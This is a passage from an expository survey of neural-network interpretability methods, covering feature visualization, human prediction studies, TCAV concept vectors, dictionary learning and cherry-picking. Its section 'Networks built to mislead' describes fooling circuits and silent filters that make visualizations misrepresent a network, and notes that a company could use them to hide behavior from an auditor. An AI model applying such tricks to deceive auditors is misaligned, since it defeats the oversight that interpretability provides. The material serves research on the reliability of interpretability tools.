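x* = arg max h(x), over all images x with ‖x‖ = ρ

Here ‖x‖ is the norm of the vector of pixel values, and ρ is a fixed number. Without this limit, the procedure could often raise the activation just by making the pixel values larger. The search starts from an image of random pixels. At each step, the program computes the gradient of h with respect to the pixels, adds a small multiple of it to the image, and rescales the image to the average norm of the training images. The search stops when the activation no longer rises much.

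Suppose a unit takes two pixels as input and computes 3x₁ + 4x₂, and the image's length is fixed at 1. The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. At the starting image (1, 0), the activation is 3. Adding a tenth of the gradient gives (1.3, 0.4), and rescaling that to length 1 gives (0.96, 0.29), where the activation is 4.04. The next step raises it to 4.56. The activation levels off at 5, when the image is (0.6, 0.8). That image is a scaled copy of the unit's weights, so it completely describes a unit this simple.

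In deeper layers, the gradient changes from step to step, so different starting points could lead to different peaks. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts for each unit and were surprised that most led to roughly the same pattern. They also tested each unit's pattern on the other units and found that it mostly excited only the unit it came from. They suggested that such a pattern "could be a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing". Their networks were small by later standards, and the inputs were handwritten digits and 12 × 12 pixel patches.

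A researcher could also look up the training images that excite a unit most. Erhan and colleagues objected that such images do not show what they have in common or which part of each one mattered. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) made this the main argument for optimization, which in their view separates what causes a unit to activate from what merely occurs alongside those causes. For example, photographs of dogs nearly always show eyes and fur together, but an optimized image could show fur alone.

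### How the researcher's taste gets into the picture

On large photograph classifiers, the plain procedure produces mostly noise, full of fine patterns that strongly excite the unit but do not occur in real life. Olah and colleagues compare the result to an optical illusion and link it to adversarial examples, which are images altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network misclassify them. They trace part of the noise to layers that skip positions or pool neighboring values, because these layers create a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

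Researchers therefore add regularizers to steer the search toward more natural-looking images. Some penalize fine detail, for instance by blurring the image at each step, but this also suppresses real detail such as sharp edges. Others shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that still excite the unit after these changes can build up. The most powerful regularizers restrict the search to images that a second model, trained on real photographs, can generate. These produce the most realistic pictures, but Olah and colleagues acknowledge that it may be unclear which parts come from the network and which from the second model. If the second model has learned from photographs in which striped animals always stand on grass, its best image for a stripe detector will probably contain grass, even if the detector ignores grass.

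Nobody knows what the correct picture for a hidden unit looks like, so researchers have mostly judged regularizers by whether the results look good. Erhan and colleagues tried keeping pixel values within the range of real images and dropped the idea because it "produced worse results". *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) introduced several new regularizers because earlier versions of the method had given less recognizable images. But recognizable images are more accurate only if units respond to things people recognize. If a unit responds to a texture that means nothing to a person, a method tuned for recognizability may hide that.

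By 2017 the method had many adjustable settings. Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 optimization steps for each image, and at every step they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5 percent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again. They also optimized the image's spatial frequencies instead of its pixels, which gave much better-looking results. They could not tell whether this change only sped up the search or also changed which local maximum it reached.

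The number of optimization steps also affects the image. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) found in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* that images made with this recipe almost always excited a unit about ten times as strongly as the photographs that excited it most. When they stopped the search at the level those photographs reached, the images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful. So for most of these units, the recognizable picture appears only at activations higher than any photograph in the dataset produces.

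### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski and colleagues tested how well optimized images help people predict a unit's behavior. In the main version of their task, a participant sees nine images that excite a unit of InceptionV1 as much as possible and nine that excite it as little as possible. These reference images are either all synthetic or all photographs. The participant then sees two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's range, and picks the one that excites the unit strongly. Guessing would be right half the time.

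In the first experiment, 10 people familiar with image networks answered questions about 45 units. They chose correctly 82 percent of the time with synthetic reference images and 92 percent with photographs. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to chance. They were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers were almost four seconds faster. The researchers had included photographs only as a simple baseline and had not expected them to be more helpful than the synthetic images.

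The second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them laypeople, and covered 80 units. With the full set of reference images, accuracy was 72 percent for synthetic images and 91 percent for photographs. With only one strongly exciting image, which is what publications often show, accuracy was about 65 percent for synthetic images and 73 percent for photographs. The experts did no better than the laypeople, so interpreting the synthetic images does not seem to require expertise.

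Critics had suspected that published visualizations came from unusually clear units, so Borowski and colleagues included nine units hand-picked for being easy to interpret, mostly from a selection by Olah's group. Participants did slightly better on these than on random units, but the difference was not significant for either synthetic images (p = 0.18) or photographs (p = 0.59). With only ten participants, the test could easily have missed a modest effect, and there was a small one when both kinds of image were analyzed together (p = 0.035). Participants did better with photographs than with synthetic images even on the hand-picked units, so an unlucky choice of units does not explain the main result.

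The task does favor photographs, because participants judge photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation is meant to predict how a unit responds to natural images. That is fair, but a participant who sees nine dogs can correctly pick a tenth without knowing whether the unit responds to the fur, the eyes or the lawn. The task therefore does not test whether optimization isolates causes, which is the advantage Olah and colleagues claimed for it.

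### Predicting the effect of a covered patch

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether feature visualizations help people understand what causes a unit to activate. They took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two copies, covering a square patch in each. The patch was placed where it reduced the unit's activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still excited the unit more. Someone who knows that a unit responds to eyes, for example, should choose the copy in which the eyes are visible.

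The researchers recruited 323 people online and gave each of them only one kind of reference image:

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Synthetic | about 68% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs, or a mix of photographs and synthetic images | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

Synthetic images helped, but no more than the alternatives did. Simple rules that ignore the unit did almost as well. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible was right 63 percent of the time, and so was choosing the copy in which the patch covered the plainer region. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher, so careless participants don't explain the results. The patches may explain part of the difficulty, because they all had the same size and shape and could not cover exactly the part that mattered. That would lower the scores for every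 kind of reference image, but it could also have hidden a small advantage for one of them.

Photographs were also more helpful than synthetic images in networks other than InceptionV1. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the first task with nine networks, 767 units and more than 1,900 participants. Photographs were more helpful in every network for which they compared the two, including one trained to resist adversarial examples, which researchers had expected to give cleaner visualizations. Its synthetic images were more helpful than those of the ordinary version, but still far less helpful than photographs. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1.

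For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues then made the task slightly harder. They kept the reference images but took the two test photographs from less extreme points in the unit's range. The strongly exciting photograph now came from around the 99th percentile, so it still excited the unit more than almost all other photographs. Accuracy fell nearly to chance with synthetic reference images. It also dropped sharply with reference photographs, and kept falling as the researchers moved to the 95th and 85th percentiles. The units people understood well in the easy version were not reliably the ones they understood in the harder versions.

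This test could be unfair if units behave differently at their highest activations than at lower ones. The researchers therefore checked whether the distribution of activations had separate peaks, which would suggest different kinds of behavior. They found a single peak that tapered off smoothly. So people who had learned what excites a unit most could say little about photographs that excited it only somewhat less.

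### Networks built to mislead

Geirhos and colleagues found two ways to build networks whose visualizations have nothing to do with their normal behavior.

Their first method, the fooling circuit, uses six units. Suppose that unit F detects feathers and unit D detects donuts. Unit E is a small classifier that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for any image from the optimization process, including the noise at the start. Three more units combine these outputs, with k a large constant:

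B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F + kE − k)

A = B + C

Suppose k is 100 and an image gives D = 3 and F = 8. If the image is a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0, C is 8 and A is 8, the same as the feather unit F. If the image is synthetic, E is 0, so B is 3, C is 0 and A is 3, the same as the donut unit D. Optimizing a synthetic image to excite A therefore follows the donut unit's gradient and produces a picture of a donut, although A does not respond to donuts in photographs.

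Geirhos and colleagues gave every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1 such a circuit, which let them rearrange the layer's visualizations as they liked. They also produced visualizations of the *Mona Lisa* by replacing D with a filter that contained a picture. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent, because E occasionally misclassified a photograph as a synthetic image.

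The second method needs no classifier. It relies on synthetic images producing higher activations than photographs do. The researchers added a "silent" filter to each unit in one layer of another network, ResNet-50. The filter combines the unit's own filter with a strong unrelated pattern, and a negative offset keeps its output at zero on natural images. When optimization pushes the activation beyond the natural range, the silent filter switches on and its pattern dominates the image. All 512 units in the layer then had nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

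These networks matter in practice if someone has a reason to deceive. Other researchers had proposed using feature visualization to audit models, and a company could use either method to hide something from an auditor. Geirhos and colleagues admit that an auditor who knew about a particular trick could probably detect it, but the company could then devise another. Most networks are not built to deceive, and for those the two methods show only that a visualization can fail to reflect what a unit responds to in normal use.

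### Different paths through an ordinary network

Geirhos and colleagues checked whether something similar happens in an unmodified network, using the last layer of InceptionV1, where each unit stands for a known class. If a visualization of the "cat" unit shows what makes the network recognize cats, it should excite mostly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

They measured this layer by layer, using the rank correlation between the activations that two images produce. They rescaled the results so that 1 is the typical similarity of two photographs from the same class and 0 is that of two photographs from different classes. Visualizations scored around 0 through the first two thirds of the network, where a visualization of "cat" was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of an airplane or a pizza would be. Similarity rose only in the last third.

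A reviewer suggested that this might happen with any unfamiliar input, so the researchers repeated the comparison with two other sets of photographs, one of which contained no ImageNet classes. In all but the last few layers, photographs of the same unfamiliar class were much more similar to each other than visualizations were to ImageNet photographs of their class. Ordinary unfamiliarity is thus not enough to explain the result, although visualizations may be much stranger than any photograph.

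Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. The evidence for this is good in the early and middle layers of this network, though it comes from ten classes and one visualization method. The pictures could still be right about the final unit, because a visualization could excite the "cat" unit through unusual activations in earlier layers and still show something that excites it in photographs. The comparison may also be too strict. It matches activations position by position, so a visualization that scattered the right parts of a cat across the picture could score poorly.

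Passing the check would not prove much either. Suppose all cows in the training images stand on grass and a unit detects only the grass. A visualization that showed a realistic cow in a meadow would pass, but anyone who concluded from it that the unit detects cows would be wrong.

### Two units with the same extremes

Geirhos and colleagues prove that no method that reports only a unit's extremes can guarantee accurate predictions of its other activations, even if better regularizers bring visualizations closer to photographs. Suppose a user has perfect visualizations, meaning the exact inputs at which a unit's activation f is highest and lowest, as well as both values. The user applies some rule to predict f for every other input from this information. One rule is always to predict the midpoint between the two values, which is never wrong by more than half the range.

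According to the theorem, no rule can guarantee an error smaller than half the range. For any rule and any f, there is another function with the same extremes for which the rule is wrong by at least that much at some input. This is true even if the user knows that f is a neural network, or that it never decreases as the input rises.

The proof compares two functions that have the same minimum and maximum at the same inputs. Between those inputs, one function stays at the minimum until halfway and then climbs to the maximum, while the other reaches the maximum by halfway and stays there. Any single prediction for the halfway point is therefore off by at least half the range for one of the functions. ReLU networks can represent both functions exactly.

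A milder example uses two smooth functions. Let x be the amount of striping in an image, from 0 to 1. One unit outputs x and another outputs x²⁰:

| Striping (x) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First unit (x) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Second unit (x²⁰) | 0 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 1 |

Both units have their minimum at 0 and their maximum at 1, so their visualizations are identical. But at x = 0.9 the first unit outputs 0.9 and the second only 0.12. The first responds to anything striped, while the second barely responds unless the stripes are almost perfect. The visualizations do not even show whether the activation at 0.9 is closer to the maximum or the minimum, and a second theorem shows that they cannot guarantee this weaker kind of prediction in general.

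If the user knows that f is a straight-line function of a single input, the two extremes determine it completely. Knowing that f changes only slowly as the input changes can also help. But users rarely know such things about a unit deep inside a network.

### Worst cases and ordinary units

The theorem concerns worst cases, and training may seldom produce units like the ones in the proof. Geirhos and colleagues respond that their counterexamples are very simple functions that a network could easily learn, but they do not establish how often networks learn them. The argument also applies to the photographs that excite a unit most, so it gives no reason to prefer them to optimized images. As Geirhos and colleagues point out, two functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and still differ almost everywhere else.

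A second reply is that the pictures do help, since people scored 82 percent with them. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction, because people's way of reading the pictures may work for some functions, but there are always other functions that produce the same pictures and for which it fails. The user cannot tell in advance which kind a unit is. The argument is mathematically correct, but it would matter little in practice if trained networks rarely contained units for which this way of reading fails.

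The experiments are more informative here than the theorem. They show that synthetic images carry information about which photographs lie at the two ends of a unit's range, but very little about photographs just below the top. Units may also be easier to read when their gradient changes direction less at the start of the optimization. Across 84 units of InceptionV1, people did better on such units (a rank correlation of −0.36). This fits the theorem, under which simpler functions are easier to predict, but a measure of how straight the whole path was showed no relationship, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

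Olah and colleagues, who developed feature visualization, never recommended relying on it alone. They wrote that by itself it would "never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and they checked their pictures against examples from the dataset. One unit seemed at first to detect the tops of dogs' heads. But when they generated several deliberately different images for it, some had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded mainly to fur texture. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this and included a spoon whose color and texture resembled dog fur.

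Showing synthetic images alongside photographs is good practice, and it rebuts the charge that the method's developers were naive. But there is little evidence that this works better than photographs alone. In the patch experiment, participants who saw five photographs and four synthetic images did no better than those who saw only one kind. Dataset examples can also mislead, since Geirhos and colleagues note that a silent filter with a lower threshold could change which photographs excite a unit most. They recommend using visualizations to form hypotheses and other evidence to confirm them.

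Olah and colleagues noted that dataset examples can show the whole range of a unit's activations, but a user who looks only at the top few loses this advantage. The top photographs, too, became much less useful when Zimmermann and colleagues moved the test to the 99th percentile of activations. The same limit applies to a dictionary feature labeled from its top-activating examples, because its strongest activations do not determine how it responds to other inputs. Testing the label requires inputs on which the feature is moderately active, weakly active and inactive.

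## Does a concept vector point to the concept it is named after?

With a feature visualization, the user looks at a picture and guesses what a unit responds to, whereas a concept vector starts with a concept the user chooses, such as stripes. The user collects pictures of the concept, and these determine a direction in the network's activations. The direction is named after the concept, but it may represent something else the pictures share, or something that merely helps distinguish them from other pictures.

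### From example pictures to a score

Kim and colleagues use concept vectors in a method called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). To test whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" classification, the user first trains a linear classifier on one layer's activations to separate pictures of striped things from random pictures. The classifier gives a concept vector v of length one, which points to the striped side of the classifier's boundary.

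Next, the user takes photographs of zebras. For each photograph x, let ∇S(x) be the gradient of the zebra score with respect to the layer's activations. The network's sensitivity to stripes is the directional derivative

∇S(x) · v

This is the rate at which the zebra score rises as the activations move in the direction v. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which this rate is positive.

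Suppose a layer has two units, v is (0.6, 0.8), and the gradients for three zebra photographs are (2, 1), (1, −1) and (0.5, 0.5). The sensitivities are 2.0, −0.2 and 0.7. Two of the three are positive, so the TCAV score is 2/3. Because the TCAV score depends only on the signs, a value near 1 means that stripes raise the zebra score for nearly all zebra photographs, but not necessarily by much.

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks for which they roughly knew how much the captions mattered. They printed captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. A network that relies on captions should do badly on photographs without them, and the TCAV scores closely matched this measure of reliance. When 50 people judged from saliency maps whether the image or the caption mattered more, they were right only 52 percent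 of the time. The experiment is good evidence that TCAV can distinguish two very different concepts, but weaker evidence that it can distinguish concepts that look alike or usually occur together.

### What the random baseline rules out

TCAV included a random baseline from the start, whereas researchers used saliency maps for years before comparing them with one. Each of TCAV's roughly 500 runs uses new random pictures and produces a score. A t-test then checks whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value expected if the direction has no consistent effect. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant that trains further vectors to separate one random set from another and compares their scores with the concept's.

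The test caught at least one misleading result. In one layer of GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), it rejected some vectors for "dotted" that had given high scores for zebras. Among the vectors that passed, "striped" was consistently the most important concept.

Passing the test makes it unlikely that the result is an accident of which random pictures the user sampled, but it does not show that the concept matters much. For example, if 500 scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, their mean is only 0.02 above 0.5 but more than four standard errors away from it.

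The test also cannot reveal a problem with the concept pictures, because they are the same in every run. If all the striped pictures show fabric, the vector may stand for fabric, and all 500 runs will still give similar results. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes using a vector trained on pictures labeled "CEO", the top three were pinstripes. They took this as a sign that the vector matched its concept, but the result also shows that a vector named "CEO" can respond to the pattern of a suit.

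The baseline also doesn't include a network with random weights. Méloux and colleagues ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT model with random weights and trained a linear classifier on its activations to separate positive from negative sentences. The classifier did better than chance, although the network had learned nothing. Positive and negative reviews use different words, and random weights can preserve some of that difference. Méloux and colleagues therefore propose repeating such analyses on randomized networks. For classifiers like this one, the comparison eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

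### Different layers and different positions

A TCAV score describes one layer, and the result may differ at other layers. Nicolson and colleagues studied this with Elements, a set of synthetic images in which they controlled the color, shape and texture of every object. They gave each pair of concept and class a consistency score, which is 1 if the concept has the same effect on the class score at every layer, whether raising or lowering it, and 0 if the layers are evenly split. With four layers, a three-to-one split gives 0.5.

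The average was 0.841 for a small network trained on Elements and 0.868 for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. So the layers mostly agreed, but 23 percent of the pairs in the first network and 14 percent in the second scored 0.5 or less. In the ResNet-50, for example, stripes counted in favor of "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer, while earlier layers were not sensitive to them.

Contradictory scores from different layers may both be correct. Suppose a unit's value before the ReLU is 1 for one image and −1 for another. Adding 2 raises the ReLU's output by 2 for the first image but only by 1 for the second. So no single vector added after the ReLU can match the effect of one added before it on every image. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that vectors from different layers capture different parts of a concept. If so, a user who tests only one layer cannot draw a conclusion about the whole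 network.

A concept vector can also depend on where the concept appears in the example pictures. A convolutional layer has a separate activation for each channel at each position in the image, and TCAV joins them all into one vector. If the example pictures show stripes mostly on the left, the vector may stand for "stripes on the left". Nicolson and colleagues deliberately made vectors for stripes on the left and for stripes on the right. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the left-side vectors got high scores, while the scores of the right-side vectors often did not differ significantly from those of random vectors. Such vectors are useful for checking whether a network is sensitive to position, but they are misleading if the user has not noticed the pattern in the example pictures.

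### Several concepts in one vector

Concepts that often occur together can end up in the same vector, which Nicolson and colleagues call entanglement. In one version of Elements, all combinations of color and shape were equally common. For the class "striped triangles", only the stripes and triangle vectors had high TCAV scores in several layers. In another version, where only triangles could be red, the red vector also had high scores for this class.

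Nicolson and colleagues call the score for red misleading. The second network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so they think it probably did not rely on color. But in that version everything red is a triangle, so a network could treat red as extra evidence for a triangle without making a mistake. The high score may reflect a mixed vector or a network that uses red, and TCAV cannot distinguish between the two.

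Kim and colleagues expected vectors for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, to overlap. They suggested training the classifier to separate one concept from the other instead of from random pictures. That helps only if the user knows which concepts might be mixed up and has pictures that show one without the other.

In their most worrying example, Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to recognize melanoma and made vectors for signs that dermatologists look for, such as irregular blood vessels. The linear classifiers were right only 50 to 65 percent of the time when the contrast was random pictures. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 percent when the contrast was pictures that lacked the sign. But with this second contrast, vectors with opposite meanings, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were often the most similar to each other, probably because they shared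 contrast pictures.

Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of vectors could give meaningful TCAV scores, because they had no confidence that the vectors represented the medical concepts. The scores still looked sensible. Many agreed across layers, and irregular features counted toward malignancy, as a doctor would expect.

### Changing the example pictures

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much a concept vector depends on the examples used to learn it. For a scene-classification network, they learned vectors for the same 32 concepts from two labeled photo collections, ADE20K and Pascal. If the vectors captured how the network represents each concept, the two vectors for the same concept should have been similar. Their cosine similarity averaged only about 0.08, so they were typically close to perpendicular.

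The vectors detected their concepts fairly well. Given one picture with the concept and one without, the vectors from ADE20K gave the higher value to the picture with the concept 92 percent of the time on average, and those from Pascal 88 percent. The two vectors for "rock" were almost exactly perpendicular, even though they scored 93 and 83 percent.

Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, measured the effect on the explanations themselves. For 50 kinds of scene, they ranked 730 concepts by importance and rescaled the ranks from 0 to 1. Switching between the same two collections changed a concept's rank under TCAV by 0.41 on average. But the change was also 0.41 for an analysis that used human labels instead of concept vectors. Much of the instability may come from differences between the photographs, which would affect any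 method that relies on them.

TCAV also differed from the analysis with human labels when both used the same photographs. For the most important concepts, the average gap was 0.13 on ADE20K and 0.41 on Pascal. The two analyses define importance differently, so not all of this gap is error. Piratla and colleagues trace the noise partly to concepts that are rare in the photographs and partly to concepts the network hardly represents. Their method, which gives less weight to uncertain concepts, reduced the change between collections to 0.19.

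More pictures from the same source make the concept vector more stable. Its variance falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, according to *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025). But the TCAV score may remain unstable, as *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) points out. If a concept has almost no effect, more examples may shrink the error in its sensitivity from 0.1 to 0.01, but the result is still as likely to be positive as negative. *α-TCAV* replaces the yes-or-no count of positive sensitivities with a smooth function that gives a sensitivity near zero a value of about ½. The original significance test already offers some protection, because scores on both sides of 0.5 tend to average out.

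Someone can also manipulate the examples deliberately. Brown and Kvinge (2021) showed in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* that slight changes to the concept pictures can make an irrelevant concept look important or an important one look irrelevant.

### Why a good classifier can point the wrong way

Even with well-chosen pictures, a vector that detects a concept perfectly can point in the wrong direction. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) explains that this happens because a vector can separate two groups of activations without describing how they differ.

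Consider a layer with two units whose activations are

s(1, 0) + n(1, 1)

Here s is 1 if the picture has stripes and 0 if it does not, and n is noise, meaning anything else that varies, such as brightness. Stripes change the activations along (1, 0), so that direction represents them. The table compares two ways of reading s from four pictures. Both take the dot product of a picture's activations with a vector.

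| Picture | s | n | Activations | Read with (1, −1) | Read with (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped, bright | 1 | 2 | (3, 2) | 1 | 3 |
| Striped, dark | 1 | −2 | (−1, −2) | 1 | −1 |
| Plain, bright | 0 | 2 | (2, 2) | 0 | 2 |
| Plain, dark | 0 | −2 | (−2, −2) | 0 | −2 |

The vector (1, −1) recovers s exactly because the noise cancels, whereas (1, 0) gives a plain, bright picture a higher value than a striped, dark one. Training a linear classifier will therefore produce (1, −1), which is 45 degrees away from the concept's direction.

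This can reverse a TCAV result. Suppose the zebra score is the first activation plus twice the second, so its gradient is (1, 2). Adding stripes to a picture raises the first activation by 1, and so the zebra score by 1. But the dot product of the gradient with the concept vector (1, −1) is −1. The TCAV score is then 0, which wrongly implies that stripes lower the zebra score in every photograph. New random pictures with the same variation in brightness produce the same vector, so all 500 runs agree and the result passes the significance test.

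The same effect may explain some of what Ramaswamy and colleagues found. If the noise in a second collection of photographs lies along (1, −1) instead of (1, 1), the best classifier is (1, 1), which is perpendicular to the first. Each classifier detects stripes perfectly in its own collection, and the network represents stripes along (1, 0) in both. Low similarity between two concept vectors therefore does not prove that the network represents the concept differently in the two collections.

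Pahde and colleagues recommend subtracting the average activation of pictures without the concept from the average of those with it. In the table, this gives (1, 0) − (0, 0), which is the correct direction. The method relies on the noise having the same average in both groups. If the striped pictures were also brighter, the vector would also reflect brightness.

To test this on real networks, they compared pictures with and without a concept they could add or remove. In every convolutional layer of VGG-16, the difference of averages was closer to the resulting change in activations, while the classifier's vector was better at detecting the concept. The first result is almost true by definition, because that change is also a difference between activations with and without the concept.

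A more demanding test used the vectors to correct a network. Pahde and colleagues put timestamps on some melanoma pictures in a training set so that networks would learn to associate timestamps with melanoma. They then trained the networks further, with a penalty for sensitivity to the timestamp vector. When every test picture had a timestamp, a ResNet-18 was 54 percent accurate without correction, 54 to 60 percent with vectors from four kinds of linear classifier, and 73 percent with the difference of averages. However, the difference of averages also lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 84 to 76 percent. In a similar experiment with X-rays of hands, three of the four classifiers' vectors worked better than the difference of averages, even though the latter is the better direction in theory.

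### Reading and writing in a sparse autoencoder

An SAE has separate encoder and decoder directions for each feature. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats the encoder as a set of linear classifiers whose labels are unknown, and the decoder as the part that represents features.

Suppose n in the example is the strength of a second feature, grass, instead of noise. An SAE that has learned both features correctly has decoder directions (1, 0) for stripes and (1, 1) for grass. To recover their strengths, its encoder needs different directions, (1, −1) for stripes and (0, 1) for grass. A large angle between a feature's encoder and decoder directions is therefore not a sign that the SAE has learned the feature incorrectly.

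One kind of evidence cannot validate both a feature's encoder direction and its decoder direction. Top-activating examples show what the encoder responds to, while steering, which means adding the decoder direction to the activations and watching the output, shows what that direction does in the network. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) notes that earlier work usually identified a feature with its decoder direction alone, and instead treats a feature as a pair of directions. A label such as "stripes" might fit the pictures that activate a feature but not the effect of steering with it.

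The decoder direction is not automatically correct either, since training may prefer a "zebra on grass" entry to separate ones for stripes and grass.

### Finding concepts without labels

Researchers looked for concepts without using labels before they applied SAEs to language models. In 2019, Amirata Ghorbani, Been Kim and colleagues introduced ACE (automatic concept extraction). It cuts pictures of one class into segments of different sizes, runs the segments through the network and clusters their activation vectors. The center of each cluster becomes a concept vector, and TCAV ranks these vectors by importance. CRAFT, which Thomas Fel and colleagues published in 2023, instead describes each activation vector as a sum of several concepts with non-negative weights.

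In the same year, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that these methods are all forms of dictionary learning. Let A be a matrix with one activation vector per row. Each method looks for a matrix V of concept directions and a matrix U of their strengths that make this error small:

‖A − UVᵀ‖²

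The methods differ only in their constraints. ACE allows only one concept per activation vector. CRAFT uses non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which allows no negative numbers in U or V. Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the directions to be perpendicular. An SAE computes U with a small neural network and limits the number of active concepts. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) extends the comparison to networks trained to recognize a list of named concepts, because these also combine concept directions with non-negative weights.

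Fel and colleagues compared three of the methods on 10 ImageNet classes, with 16,000 images per class. For a ResNet-50, they found:

| Method | Reconstruction error | Share of strengths equal to zero | Change between data subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Clustering, as in ACE | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| NMF, as in CRAFT | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

PCA had the smallest reconstruction error, but its directions changed most when Fel and colleagues extracted them from different parts of the data. Choosing a method by reconstruction error alone would therefore have given them the least stable dictionary. They preferred NMF as a compromise, partly because earlier studies with people had found its concepts easy to interpret.

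A dictionary also reverses the order of TCAV, because its directions are found first and a person or a language model names them afterwards. The user's idea of a concept can no longer distort the direction, although the choice of training data still can. But TCAV's significance test does not carry over directly, because there is no set of concept pictures to hold fixed while the random pictures change. Researchers have to find other baselines for both the directions and their names.

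## Were the examples shown to readers typical?

A paper has room for only a few dozen of the millions of features in a large dictionary. Researchers choose which features to show, which inputs to show for each one, and which dataset to search for those inputs. Each choice can make a method look better than it is, even if every example is genuine and nobody means to mislead.

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that interpretability researchers relied too much on intuition and often assumed, without checking, that an example represented the thing it illustrated. They warned that inspecting pictures by eye can lead to cherry-picking, "intentionally or unintentionally", and that a striking picture can make people feel they understand a network even if the picture is inaccurate. In one of their two case studies, on saliency maps, they cited the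 failed randomization tests and two studies in which people used the maps to try to predict a network's behavior. The maps did not help in one study and helped only a little in the other.

Many claims in the field were also hard to refute. Leavitt and Morcos give the example "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN [deep neural network] function". No observation would clearly contradict it. The claim that such neurons exist can be tested, but it reveals little about how the network works. A strong hypothesis would predict, for example, that removing neurons that respond to curves lowers accuracy on round objects, and that removing the more selective ones lowers it more.

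### Clear units and important units

The other case study was research on single units, which often focused on units that were easy to understand. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether such units matter more to the network than others. They measured how strongly each unit favors one class of images:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

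Here μ_max is the unit's highest average activation for any class, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8, while one that averages 0.5 and 0.4 scores 0.11.

The researchers then set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much this damaged the network. In a network for handwritten digits, selectivity and damage were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.095). In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage. This correlation came mostly from the early layers and was absent in the later ones. In an ImageNet network, selective units were no more important than others. Morcos and Barrett (2018) wrote in a summary for general readers, *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, that "cat neurons" were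 no more important than confusing ones.

The experiment is limited because it measured selectivity for classes, not for simpler features such as curves. Removing one unit may also do little damage because other units carry the same information. Leavitt and Morcos cite a study that removed many units together and found selectivity mildly beneficial. Another study they cite, of language networks, found that removing selective units did more damage than removing others. In later work, Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity, and the networks performed as well or even better. So at least in image classifiers, a set of clear examples can describe each unit shown accurately and still explain little about how the network works.

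### One neuron with three meanings

The choice of dataset can change what a unit seems to mean, so searching only one dataset can give a clear but misleading answer. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most activated units in the last layer of BERT. Among questions from the website Quora, unit 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, its top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

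To find out how common this was, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Each set contained either the top sentences for a randomly chosen unit, the top sentences for a random direction, or random sentences. Two annotators judged each set without knowing which kind it was. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for units, 82 percent of the sets for random directions, and 14 percent of the sets of random sentences. Across four datasets, each unit had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

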